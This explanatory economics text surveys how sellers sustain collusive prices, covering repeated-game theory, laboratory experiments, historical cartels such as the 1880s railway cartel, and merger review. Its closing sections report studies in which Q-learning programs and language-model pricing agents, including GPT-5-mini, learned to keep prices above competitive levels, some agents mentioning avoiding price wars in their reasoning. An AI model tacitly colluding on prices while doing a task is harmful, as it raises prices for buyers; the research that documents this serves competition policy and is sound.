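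In one model, firms choose quantities, and some of them, the "bad apples", always produce the one-shot equilibrium quantity, perhaps because they don't realise that the others are trying to collude. As the number of firms grows, the industry's total profit approaches zero, however patient the firms are.

In the plain price game, if one seller always charges 20, nobody else can sell at a higher price. If each seller has an independent 1 per cent chance of behaving this way, a group of 50 has a 60.5 per cent chance of containing no such seller, but a group of 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. Posting prices doesn't help, because everyone can see who is charging 20 but nobody can stop it. Such a seller would do less damage if its capacity were limited, since it couldn't serve every buyer.

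*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) extends the analysis to games in which players can reward or punish particular individuals. Large groups can cooperate despite a few bad apples only if they can push a defector's payoff below the average. In the paper's example of a public good, which benefits everyone, rewarding contributors isn't enough, but fining non-contributors can work.

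Sellers who compete on price have little scope for this kind of punishment. If one seller always charges 21, the others can take its customers only by charging less than 21, which leaves them almost no profit. A seller who made a mistake and wants to return to the high price can stand aside for 51 periods, but this requires that seller's cooperation. The Quebec federation, by contrast, can impound a producer's syrup without the producer's cooperation.

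## Do people in laboratory markets behave this way?

Patient sellers can sustain a high price if each expects the others to keep to it, but the theory doesn't explain how they come to expect this. Laboratory markets show how often people manage to sustain a high price. Experimenters can set the number of sellers, their costs and the chance of another round, and they can either prevent communication or read every message.

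### Markets with two to eight sellers

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had students play a close copy of the plain price game. Each of 300 simulated buyers wanted one unit and would pay up to 100 for it. The sellers had no costs, and each could serve the whole market. In every period they chose whole-number prices from 0 to 100, and the buyers went to the cheapest seller. Sellers who tied for the lowest price shared the buyers equally. Everyone then saw all the prices.

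The students stayed in the same group of two, four, six or eight throughout. In the first part, they could not communicate. It lasted at least 20 periods, and after that there was a 5/6 chance of another period each time. A second part had the same rules, except that the students could exchange typed messages for a minute before choosing each price. Fonseca and Normann ran six markets of each size. The table gives the average price that buyers paid, leaving out the opening periods.

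| Sellers | Critical discount factor | Average price without talk | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

People discount little within an hour, so δ here comes from the chance of another period. Once the market can end, δ is 5/6, or about 0.83. If four sellers all charge 100, each earns 7,500 per period and can expect 45,000 over six periods, including the current one. A seller that undercut the others by 1 would earn only 29,700. The high price is even easier to sustain in the early periods, when many more are certain to follow. Yet when sellers could not communicate, the average price in four-seller markets was 6.

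With eight sellers, the theory fails in the opposite direction. At a price of 100, each earns 3,750 per period and expects 22,500 in all, so it should undercut. Because prices are whole numbers, eight sellers could sustain a price of at most 4 once the market can end. Yet when they could talk, they averaged a price of 38.7 in the last five periods.

Prices fell as the number of sellers rose, both with and without talk, as the critical discount factor predicts. But without talk, most of the fall came between two sellers and four. Fonseca and Normann note that earlier experiments with quantity-setting sellers had found the same pattern, which Huck, Normann and Oechssler summed up as "two are few and four are many".

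Even two sellers rarely reached the most profitable price without talking. The market price was never 100, and it was 99 in only about 2 per cent of periods. With talk, it was 99 or 100 in about three quarters of periods. In larger groups, some sellers posted high prices to encourage others to follow. In eight-seller markets without talk, the average posted price was 29, but buyers paid about 1 because the seller with the lowest price took all the business.

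Prices were higher in all 24 markets when sellers could talk. The increase was largest with four sellers, at 75, compared with 43 for two sellers and 54 for eight. Two sellers had less to gain because they already kept the price fairly high without talking, and eight had trouble keeping an agreement even when they could talk. Coleff and Rubbini's argument that the gain from colluding can rise with the number of sellers seems to apply here too, even though the products are identical. But there were only six markets of each size, and only the difference between two and four sellers came close to statistical significance.

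### When four sellers stop talking

Fonseca and Normann also ran six four-seller markets in the reverse order. The average price was 89.0 while the sellers could talk and 67.0 afterward. In four-seller markets where the sellers had never been able to talk, the average price was 6.0.

Practice doesn't explain the difference. In six other markets, four sellers played both parts without talking, and the price averaged 2.8 in the first part and 5.7 in the second. The sellers who had talked faced the same buyers, costs and chance of the game continuing as those who hadn't, but they had already agreed on a price and seen the others charge it. This fits Farrell's view that the shared understanding is the hardest part of collusion.

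The understanding between sellers weakened over time. Prices drifted down after communication ended, and results varied widely between markets, so the average price of 67.0 is rough. It is still more than ten times the price in markets without communication.

### Possible, but too risky

A high price can be an equilibrium and still be too risky to try. A seller who charges 100 sells nothing if any rival charges less. Doubt about what rivals will do, which economists call strategic uncertainty, matters most at the start, before sellers have seen how the others behave.

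The running example shows how the risk grows with the number of sellers. Suppose each seller either follows grim trigger at a price of 60, or slightly undercuts that price in the first period and charges cost afterwards. Each seller thinks that any given rival will follow grim trigger with probability b, independently of the others. If a seller follows it too, it earns a profit only if all n − 1 rivals do the same, so its expected profits are worth

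b^(n−1) × (π/n) / (1 − δ).

If it undercuts instead, it shares the market in the first period with any rivals who also undercut, and it earns nothing later. Its expected profit is

(π/n) × (1 + b + b² + … + b^(n−1)).

Following grim trigger is therefore at least as good if

b^(n−1) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 + b + b² + … + b^(n−1).

When b is 1, each seller is certain of the others, and this is the usual condition, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. When b is one half, each rival is as likely to undercut as not, and the condition becomes

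δ ≥ 1 − 1/(2^n − 1).

| Sellers | Critical discount factor | Discount factor needed if b is one half | Smallest sufficient b at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 60% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.984 | 83% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.996 | 94% |

At a δ of 0.9, all these groups could sustain a price of 60 if each seller were sure the others would keep to it. But if each seller thinks a rival is as likely to undercut as not, only groups of two or three would try to sustain that price.

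This explains only part of what happened in Fonseca and Normann's silent markets. At the start, the sellers could expect about 25 periods, so a seller in a group of four should have been willing to risk the high price if it thought each rival had about a 40 per cent chance of doing the same. But this calculation assumes that everyone has the same high price in mind. When sellers are unsure which price to charge, opening high is riskier, because a seller who opens at 100 sells nothing if a rival opens at 70, even if both hope to collude.

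### Larger groups with the same critical discount factor

Adding a seller to the price game raises both the critical discount factor and strategic uncertainty. To separate the two effects, experimenters have used versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the critical discount factor is the same for every group size.

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) paid each player $20 for a round when everyone cooperated and $11 when everyone defected. A player who defected while all the others cooperated got $29, and a player who cooperated while anyone else defected got $2. As in price competition, a single defector could therefore spoil the outcome for everyone else. The chance of another round was 0.75, above the critical discount factor of (29 − 20)/(29 − 11), or 0.5, which was the same for every group size.

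Strategic uncertainty still depends on group size. Cooperating in the first round is worthwhile only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that all the other players will cooperate. A player in a pair must therefore think the other player is at least 33 per cent likely to cooperate, while a player in a group of four must think each of the other three is at least 69 per cent likely to, because 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about a third.

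In a second version of the game, defecting was less tempting and cooperating less risky. A lone defector got $21, and a player who cooperated while somebody else defected got $10. With these payoffs, groups of different sizes could face the same level of strategic uncertainty. The participants played 20 games with changing partners, and the table shows how often they cooperated in the last five.

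| Players | Payoff of a lone defector | Confidence needed in each other player | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $29 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $21 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $29 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | $21 | 69% | 36% | 19% |

When the group grew from two to four with the $29 payoff, cooperation almost disappeared, although the critical discount factor was still 0.5. Boczoń and colleagues had used data from earlier two-player games to predict cooperation in later rounds. They predicted 37 per cent for the first two rows and 16 per cent for the other two. The predictions were close except in the third row, where cooperation was far lower.

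The model predicted first-round choices less accurately. Many participants cooperated at first when they had little to lose if others didn't, even in groups of ten. But in the last five games, no group of ten had a round in which everyone cooperated.

Changing the size of a group partway through had similar effects. When players moved from groups of four to pairs, first-round cooperation immediately rose from 18 to 60 per cent. When they moved from pairs to groups of four, it stayed high at first but fell to 17 per cent by the end. If sellers react the same way, a merger could raise prices quickly, while new competitors might take longer to bring them down.

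*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) reports an experiment with groups of two, three, four, six or nine players. In one version of the game, each player earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. A lone defector earned 18, and a lone cooperator earned 6. In other cases, the payoff depended on the share of the other players who cooperated, so one defector did less damage in a large group than in the price game. Players could change their choice at any moment, and a game lasted a minute on average.

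Across all versions, players in pairs cooperated 57 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for players in groups of nine. Groups of two and three learned to cooperate more as they played more games, but larger groups did not. Groups of four or more rarely had everyone cooperating at once.

The decline again fits strategic uncertainty, but the predicted thresholds don't match the results. If each other seller is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the version above requires a δ of 0.67 in a pair and 0.996 in a group of nine. The software updated ten times a second, which gives a δ of about 0.998 from one update to the next, so by this test cooperating was worth the risk in every group. People can't react that fast. If they take a full second, δ is about 0.98, which is too low for groups of nine but high enough for groups of six, and groups of six also failed to cooperate.

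Martínez-Martínez and Normann also let some participants choose any level of cooperation between none and full. Cautious players could have started low and raised their level gradually, but too few were willing to raise theirs first, so cooperation was much lower than when players had only two choices. Sellers can also choose among many prices, so they may find it harder to collude than players in the usual two-choice prisoner's dilemma do.

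Price experiments also suggest that the critical discount factor doesn't fully explain when sellers collude. Fonseca and Normann mention that Dufwenberg and Gneezy studied the same price game in 2000 but matched the sellers at random, so a seller couldn't count on meeting the same rival again to punish a price cut. Boczoń and colleagues cite that study among those in which collusion becomes less likely with more sellers, often as soon as there are more than two. Because of the random matching, fear of a particular rival's punishment can't explain the higher prices in Dufwenberg and Gneezy's smallest markets.

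*Bertrand colludes more than Cournot* (2007) reports that experiments often find significantly more tacit collusion when sellers set prices than when they set quantities, even though three or more sellers need more patience to sustain collusion in price-setting markets.

### What talk can and cannot do

If players fail to cooperate mainly because they doubt that the others will, letting them talk should help. Boczoń and colleagues tested this in the groups of four with the $29 payoff, where almost nobody had cooperated. When the players could chat before each game, cooperation rose to 98.8 per cent in the first round and 80.6 per cent in later rounds.

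The experimenters then lowered the chance of another round from three quarters to one half, the critical discount factor. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but only for a player who was certain that the other three would cooperate. With chat, 30 per cent cooperated in the first round, but only 4.4 per cent did in later ones. Chat helped players cooperate when another round was likely enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but it didn't make up for too low a chance of another round.

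Fonseca and Normann's groups of eight did better than this result would suggest. When they could talk, they charged much more than the theory allows. This may be because they could talk before every period, not only at the start, and knew the market would last at least 20 periods. Another possible reason is that they played one long game with talk, while Boczoń and colleagues' participants played ten and so had more chances to learn that cheating was profitable. Prices in the eight-seller markets fell significantly over time and might have fallen further in a longer experiment.

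When sellers in Fonseca and Normann's markets could exchange messages, one of them usually proposed a price of 100 straight away. In 14 of the 24 markets, all sellers charged it in the first period in which they could talk. A few markets took turns instead, with one seller charging 99 and the others 100. Taking turns requires more patience, because a seller has to wait for its profit. The critical discount factor is about 0.62 for two sellers and 0.91 for eight. Yet nobody in these markets undercut the seller whose turn it was.

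Threats were rare in these conversations, but they may be particularly useful for collusion. In the experimental game in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), cooperation was an equilibrium if the players understood that cheating would be punished. Credible threats to punish cheating increased collusion more than any other kind of message, though promises to collude also helped. When players could send only messages from a limited set, they made no credible threats, even though the set allowed threats of punishment.

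### Do people use grim trigger?

It is hard to tell from people's choices alone which strategy they are using. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, lead to the same choices as long as everyone cooperates. After a defection, a player using tit-for-tat would cooperate again if the other player did, but one using grim trigger would not.

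The usual solution is a statistical method that Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. It estimates which mixture of strategies from a given list best explains the choices in an experiment. In their later survey of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a short list that included grim trigger, tit-for-tat and always defecting generally accounted for more than three quarters of the strategies people used.

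In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2023) had teams of two make each decision together and recorded their discussions. Mutual cooperation paid 105, mutual defection paid 75, and a lone defector got 175 while the other side got 5. The critical discount factor was therefore 0.7, and there was a 90 per cent chance of another round. Two people read each team's messages and identified its intended strategy. The table compares their classifications with statistical estimates for the same teams.

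| Strategy | Early games, from discussions | Later games, from discussions | Early games, estimated from choices | Later games, estimated from choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 52% | 32% | 44% | 25% |
| Grim trigger and its variants | 31% | 51% | 3% | 9% |
| Tit-for-tat and its variants | 16% | 16% | 54% | 66% |

Grim trigger looks like the most common approach in experienced players' discussions but looks rare in their choices. Cooper and Kagel explain that teams seldom planned for every possibility. A typical team decided to cooperate for a few rounds and switch to defecting if the other team didn't cooperate. If cooperation then broke down, the team improvised and often tried cooperating again, so its choices looked like tit-for-tat even though it hadn't planned to play that way.

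Many of the teams in the second row also planned to be more lenient than grim trigger allows. In the later games, 29 per cent planned to play plain grim trigger, and another 17 per cent planned to tolerate two or three defections before giving up on the other team. About 6 per cent planned to defect at around the tenth round because games lasted ten rounds on average. This was a mistake, because the chance of another round was always 90 per cent.

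The 32 teams that began by always defecting did so mainly because they feared that the other team would defect. Most of them later switched to a cooperative strategy, often after long discussions, hoping that the other team would follow, and 20 were using one in their last game. One team complained that "this is all so hard without communication". Only 3 of the 26 teams that started with a cooperative strategy ended by always defecting.

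Individuals playing the same game became more cooperative too, but more slowly, and they switched back and forth more often. Companies usually make pricing decisions in groups, so the teams may be a better guide to how companies behave, though two students are still very different from a pricing department.

### Punishing and forgiving

People who can talk don't punish nearly as harshly as grim trigger requires. In 19 cases in Fonseca and Normann's markets with talk, all the sellers had been charging 100 and somebody then cheated by charging 99. In eight of these cases, the price was still at least 99 in the next period. In the other eleven it fell further, but usually not to cost.

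In one two-seller market, the seller who had cheated apologised and offered to charge 100 in the next period while the other charged 99. The victim would get the whole market for that period, much as in Farrell and Maskin's unequal punishments.

Forgiveness was less successful in one of the eight-seller markets. The sellers charged 100 for twelve periods, and then one of them charged 99. Another threatened a price war, the culprit apologised, and they all agreed to go back to 100. Two sellers undercut in the next period and a third did so in the one after. Each time, somebody demanded punishment, but the group decided to try 100 again. When two sellers undercut yet again, others cut their price to zero for one period, but this didn't restore the agreement. The price averaged 38.4 over the remaining seven periods.

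Price wars were hard to end, so sellers had good reason to hesitate before starting one. Even when sellers could talk to each other, if the price was below 99 in one period, the chance that it would be 100 in the next was 19 per cent with two sellers, 9 per cent with four, 4 per cent with six and 1 per cent with eight.

Cooper and Kühn found that the chance to renegotiate after a price cut made collusion more successful, although in theory it should make collusion harder. Fonseca and Normann mention another experiment, by Camera, Casari and Bigoni, in which the chance to renegotiate did not reduce cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

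One possible explanation is that sellers also use talk to punish. After a price cut in one of Fonseca and Normann's four-seller markets, a seller wrote "YOU'VE BETRAYED MY TRUST COMPLETELY", and the price then returned to 100. Unlike a price war, a rebuke costs the other sellers nothing, but it can still be unpleasant for the seller who cheated. The theory leaves this out because it assumes that sellers care only about profit.

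In *Collusion among many firms*, Roux and Thöni (2015) studied markets with two, four, six and eight sellers who chose quantities. In some of the markets, participants could punish a particular competitor without hurting the rest. This led to more collusion in markets of every size, and in those with more than two sellers, the effect grew with the number of sellers. The result supports Sugaya and Wolitzky's argument that large groups need individual sanctions.

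## Do actual sellers punish price cuts this way?

Actual sellers have started price wars over suspected cheating, but in the best-studied cases the wars ended and the high price returned. Many cartels also found ways to deal with cheats that cost less than a price war. The most detailed evidence comes from an American railway cartel of the 1880s, whose weekly records of rates and shipments survive.

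### The railways from Chicago to the East Coast

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railways that carried freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the East Coast. In a lecture at MIT, Ellison (2022) describes its three members, the New York Central, the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore and Ohio. They had spent heavily on track but could carry an extra load cheaply, so rates close to marginal cost would have ruined them. American law did not forbid cartels until 1887.

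The railways hired a cartel consultant, Albert Fink, who announced an official rate each week and paid people to count the loaded wagons leaving Chicago. So each railway knew how much the others carried, but not what they charged, because any of them could secretly offer a shipper a discount.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of data to test whether railway rates fell because of price wars or only because demand was weak. Ships on the Great Lakes carried grain more cheaply than trains, but ice stopped them for several months a year. Demand for rail transport then rose whether or not there was a price war, so Porter could separate the effect of demand from a change in the railways' behaviour.

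Porter identified price wars in two ways. When he relied on reports in a trade newspaper, rates were about 46 per cent higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars, after allowing for demand and costs. When he used a statistical model to infer which weeks were price wars, the difference was about 72 per cent and the model fitted the data much better. By this measure, the railways were in price wars for about 28 per cent of the weeks. The average rate was about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars. Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in rates.

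At the start of the first war, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a single week. It later reached 12, which Ellison believes was below cost, and then jumped back up. The cost of moving grain could not have halved in a week, so the drop looks like a deliberate change in pricing, and it was clearly temporary.

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-estimated the model and let the chance of a war depend on whether there had been one the week before. Cooperation had about a 97 per cent chance of continuing into the next week, and a war had about a 93 per cent chance. These figures imply that cooperation lasted 38 weeks on average and wars 14 weeks. Ellison counts between eight and eleven wars, which would make them shorter, at 8 to 12 weeks each. Both estimates are close to the ten-week wars in Green and Porter's theoretical example.

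Porter had also estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the rate reduced shipments by only 0.8 per cent. This was puzzling, because a profitable cartel in that position should have charged more. Ellison's estimate of 1.8 per cent removes the puzzle. If the railways charged marginal cost during wars, their margin in cooperative weeks was about 85 per cent of a monopolist's. This fits the theory that sellers who can't see each other's prices do best to charge slightly less than a monopolist.

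### What started the wars?

If the railways used price wars to deter secret discounts, wars should have followed weeks in which a railway seemed to be cheating. The railways could see shipments but not prices, so unusually high sales were grounds for suspicion. Ellison found that a war was somewhat more likely after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total shipments had been unusually high.

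These effects were only marginally significant and too weak to deter cheating. Ellison estimates that cheating could gain a railway about 10 per cent of the market while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points. Fink may have been too reluctant to start wars, or he may have responded to evidence that is poorly measured in the surviving data. It is hard to tell which, because there are at most eleven wars to study.

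Ellison also found periods when demand was suspiciously high, which suggests that some railways did give secret discounts. Nobody cheats in Green and Porter's equilibrium, so their theory explains the pattern of temporary price wars better than it explains how the railways behaved between those wars.

Later work supports the idea that surprises started the price wars. In *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009) added data on the grain market and on other transport rates. They found that unexpected shocks in the grain market, rather than demand cycles, set off the cartel's unstable periods. In the published version, *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (2013), they used spot and futures prices in Chicago and New York to separate these shocks from changes that traders expected.

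### Dealing with cheats without a price war

American sugar refiners responded to cheating more mildly. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, the refiners' trade association in the late 1920s and 1930s. The Institute standardised business practices rather than fixing prices or output, so that a refiner couldn't easily hide a price cut in special terms for a favoured customer. At the meetings, refiners discussed whether somebody had cheated and explained actions that others might misread. Some refiners cheated, but their rivals retaliated only to a limited extent.

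Other cartels made the cheat pay compensation. Harrington's *How Do Cartels Operate?* draws on about 20 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004. The cartels monitored prices and, more importantly, sales. Some used buy-backs, as the lysine cartel did. In the running example, suppose A sells 25 units at 60 and B sells only 15. If A buys five of its units from B at 60 instead of making them itself, each earns 800, as agreed. A gains nothing by overselling, and buyers still pay the high price.

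In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed a wide range of cartel studies and found that successful cartels much prefer monitoring to price wars. Members set up joint sales agencies or regularly report their sales to each other or to a third party. Senior executives often decide the general policy, while lower-level managers handle the monitoring and day-to-day negotiations.

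The threat of a price war may still matter. A cartel member can't enforce a buy-back in court, so a company must have some other reason to pay, and it may fear that refusing would end the agreement. If that fear is enough to make it pay, no price war happens and the threat doesn't show up in price data.

### How long do cartels last?

In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow compare, cartels lasted 3.7 to 10 years on average, depending on the study. Many collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades. In a sample of 42 international cartels that authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, the average was about five years. A cartel in aluminium phosphide lasted only from January to November 1990, because a major producer refused to raise its prices. A cartel in sorbates, a group of food preservatives, lasted from 1979 to 1997.

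Cheating sometimes ended cartels, but the most common causes of collapse were new competitors and disagreements over terms, such as how to adjust the agreement when demand changed. Bargaining sometimes became easier as members gained experience, but the risk of entry grew the longer prices stayed high. Grim trigger deters only cheating, so even a perfectly credible punishment would not prevent entry or disagreements over terms.

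It can also be hard to tell when a cartel has ended. Levenstein and Suslow count a railway cartel formed in the American Midwest in 1879 as three separate episodes, which lasted 1.7 years on average. Porter would treat price wars among such railways as part of a single working cartel. The same fall in prices can therefore count as evidence either that punishment works or that collusion has failed.

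The link between a cartel's number of members and its success is weaker than the critical discount factor suggests. Levenstein and Suslow found many successful cartels in industries with many firms, but these almost always relied on a trade association. Where the law restricts what such associations can do, cartels are much more likely to succeed in concentrated industries. Having many members therefore seems to matter mainly because it makes a cartel harder to organise and monitor.

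### Which cartels do we know about?

Known cartels aren't a random sample of all cartels. Suppose the authorities have a one-in-ten chance each year of discovering each cartel. They will discover 10 per cent of those that would last one year, but 65 per cent of those that would last ten. Long-lived cartels would then be over-represented among prosecutions, although prosecution also cuts some of them short. Cartels may also escape notice because they keep few records or have loyal members, regardless of how long they last.

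Historical case studies have a different bias, because researchers choose industries with good records and an interesting history. In Levenstein and Suslow's 19 case-study industries, cartels lasted 14 years on average, but the median was six. The De Beers diamond cartel, which went a century without breaking down, accounts for part of the difference.

Levenstein and Suslow also deliberately left out tacit collusion. The firms they studied had communicated, and communication makes a large difference to prices in laboratory markets. Their evidence is therefore of little use for judging whether the threat of punishment alone can keep prices high.

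### Petrol stations that undercut each other

Some petrol markets show how sellers respond to price cuts when there is no known agreement. In his lecture, Ellison describes data that Mike Noel collected in Toronto in the early 2000s. Noel's girlfriend recorded the prices at 14 petrol stations on her way to and from work. About once a week, prices jumped sharply and then fell in small steps, although wholesale prices didn't follow this pattern.

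In Ellison's account of a model by Maskin and Tirole, two sellers take turns setting prices, and each responds only to the rival's current price. In one equilibrium, they undercut each other step by step until the price reaches cost. Each then waits for the other to raise its price. When one does, the cycle starts again. Average profits are positive, but neither seller punishes a past price cut. Pricing at cost forever, the punishment in grim trigger, isn't an equilibrium in this model.

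*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) cites a study by Assad and colleagues of pricing software at German petrol stations. Stations that adopted the software increased their margins only if they had local competitors, and in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. The software therefore seems to weaken competition, but the change in margins doesn't show whether it does so by punishing price cuts.

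### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Researchers can test for punishment by making a program cut its price in a simulated market and watching how its rival responds. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues did this in 2020 with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. According to Ellison's summary, two programs with equal costs chose among 15 prices, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. Each program kept a record of only the previous period's two prices. For each of the 225 possible pairs, it estimated how profitable each of its 15 possible next prices would be. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated its estimates from the resulting profits.

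The programs' profits usually ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly level. With four programs, profits were still more than halfway to the monopoly level. A price cut usually set off a temporary price war, after which the programs gradually returned to the high price.

The programs likely returned to the high price because each sometimes tried random prices while it was learning. Under grim trigger, the first such experiment would have ended the high price for good, just as a mistake would. Their short memory doesn't explain the return, because a program can follow grim trigger by looking only at the previous period's prices. It charges the high price only if both prices were high in that period, so once either program cuts its price, both charge the low price from then on.

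Ellison notes, however, that prices were above the one-shot equilibrium even when δ was close to zero. A future price war can't deter a program that gives no weight to future profits, so at least some of the high prices must have another cause, such as a failure to learn the most profitable response. Prices did rise with δ once it exceeded 0.5, which fits the theory better.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) summarises several objections. The programs needed about 1.5 million rounds to learn to collude, which would take more than 40 years if prices changed every 15 minutes. They also used identical settings, which competing firms might not choose without some prior coordination. And a firm might earn more by using a different kind of program.

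### Would firms choose programs that collude?

Luo and colleagues tested whether collusion survives when firms choose their programs strategically. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs and then matched programs that had not trained together. Without further learning, most of these pairs earned less than they would have by charging the competitive price.

The researchers then let the programs keep learning for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes. They treated each firm as choosing a type of program and a learning speed, and looked for pairs of choices that neither firm would want to change. When both firms had a cost of 1, one such pair raised profits about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and another about 50 per cent. When one firm's cost was 0.8, collusion no longer persisted, because the lower-cost firm did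 better with a program that competed.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats among the trained pairs. Ellison notes that the strategies in the 2020 study came close to a Nash equilibrium but were not subgame perfect. Yet some of Luo and colleagues' programs were "robustly" collusive: they still earned high profits against a rival that chose its most profitable response.

These findings are compatible because a human seller might back down from a threat that is unprofitable to carry out, while a program keeps following its rule until it learns a different one or its owner replaces it. Some threats that would be empty from a person may therefore be effective from a program.

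In Lamba and Zhuk's theory, each firm chooses a rule that sets its price according to its rival's current price. The rules respond almost instantly, but firms can replace them only occasionally. Suppose there are only two prices, high and low, and firm A's rule always charges the low one. Firm B can choose a rule that copies A's price. B charges the low price for now, but when A next changes its rule, A will do best to choose one that starts at the high price and then copies B.

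Always charging the low price is therefore not an equilibrium in this model, so firms can't use it as a permanent punishment. They still end up charging high prices, because a rule that immediately copies price cuts makes cutting unprofitable. This result assumes strategies don't depend on past events that no longer affect profits. When Lamba and Zhuk drop that assumption, many more outcomes become possible, including competitive ones.

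### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without millions of rounds of training. Keppo and colleagues derived the conditions for grim trigger when two sellers differ in patience or in access to data, and then tested the predictions with pricing agents. In their model, both sellers have to be patient enough, so one impatient seller is enough to prevent collusion. To show the effect of data, let G be a seller's gain from undercutting, L its loss per period after punishment begins, and ρ the chance that its rival detects a price cut. The seller keeps to the high price if

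δ ≥ G / (G + ρL).

In the running example, G and L are both 800, so δ must be at least 1/(1 + ρ). This minimum is 0.50 if the rival detects every cut, 0.67 if it detects half of them and 0.91 if it detects one in ten. A seller is therefore most tempted to cheat when its rival is unlikely to detect the cut.

Keppo and colleagues told each agent its cost and a discount factor of 0.95 or zero, and showed it up to 100 rounds of past results. They didn't give the agents the demand formula or require them to use grim trigger. They ran each combination of agents ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run early if the prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

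Two patient agents charged about $1.80, compared with $1.47 in the one-shot equilibrium and a monopoly price of $1.92. In one run, only one agent could see its rival's past prices. It settled at $1.55, slightly below its rival's $1.60. This fits the prediction that sellers undercut rivals who can't detect the cut.

The agents' behavior only approximately matches grim trigger. The model predicts competitive prices whenever one agent has a δ of zero, but the agents still charged more than the competitive price if the other agent was patient.

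The results for larger groups of sellers depend on the benchmark. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, but their demand formula implies different competitive and monopoly prices for each number of sellers. The table uses the correct benchmark for each group.

| Patient agents | Average price | One-shot equilibrium price | Monopoly price | Share of the way to monopoly |
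|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 26% |

Three agents charged more than two partly because the monopoly price is higher with three products. Five agents charged about 15 per cent more than five competitive sellers would, although their prices seemed almost competitive when compared with the two-seller benchmark. The five agents' prices never settled, so the 15 per cent figure is based on the average of the lowest prices in the final round.

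Collusion also depended on which programs were competing. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never reached a stable high price within 1,000 rounds. A large and a small version of the same model colluded at prices 21 per cent above the competitive level, and the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

When Keppo and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. So many buyers would stay away at that price that each agent would earn only about 7 per cent more than in competition. High prices alone do not prove that collusion succeeded. When instructed to avoid collusion, the agents charged about $1.04, close to the cost of $1.

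The agents often mentioned avoiding price wars in their written reasoning. But the experiments compared price levels without forcing an agent to cut its price, so they don't show how the other agent would have responded.

Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, in 50-round games with four possible prices. Before each game, they gave the model different instructions and, in most cases, a record of earlier play against another opponent. Most of the resulting strategies resembled grim trigger, because once cooperation broke down, both sides usually kept charging competitive prices. One strategy was more forgiving and could restore cooperation by repeatedly trying a high price. The model used this strategy when given a record of play against tit-for-tat and instructions that suggested predicting the rival's strategy and responding to it.

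When GPT-5-mini had no earlier record and no advice on strategy, it charged the competitive price unless the game started with high prices. Keppo and colleagues got very high prices from the same model, so the results depend heavily on the instructions and the market's design.

### How authorities use the theory in merger review

Competition authorities use the theory to assess a merger's "coordinated effects", meaning whether it would help the remaining sellers collude. The European Commission's 2004 guidelines on horizontal mergers (those between competitors) set out three conditions for lasting coordination. The firms must be able to monitor each other, there must be a credible way to deter them from breaking from the coordination, and outsiders such as customers or new competitors must not be able to undermine the result.

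Authorities may also worry about a merger that would remove a "maverick", a firm unusually likely to undercut the others. Levenstein and Suslow explain that collusion may become easier if a more cooperative firm buys the maverick. In the theory, the maverick could be the seller with the lowest discount factor, or the one that gains most from undercutting.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities should also check whether a merger would give firms' pricing software more similar objectives, such as the same time horizon. They see their results on data access as supporting the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, which targeted pricing software's use of competitors' non-public information.

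Farrell thinks competition economists rely too much on trigger strategies. The theory assumes that sellers already have a shared understanding, and it often implies that they could share the monopoly profit even in markets with many firms. If hundreds of sellers could already collude before a merger, the critical discount factor is of little use for judging whether the merger would make collusion more likely.

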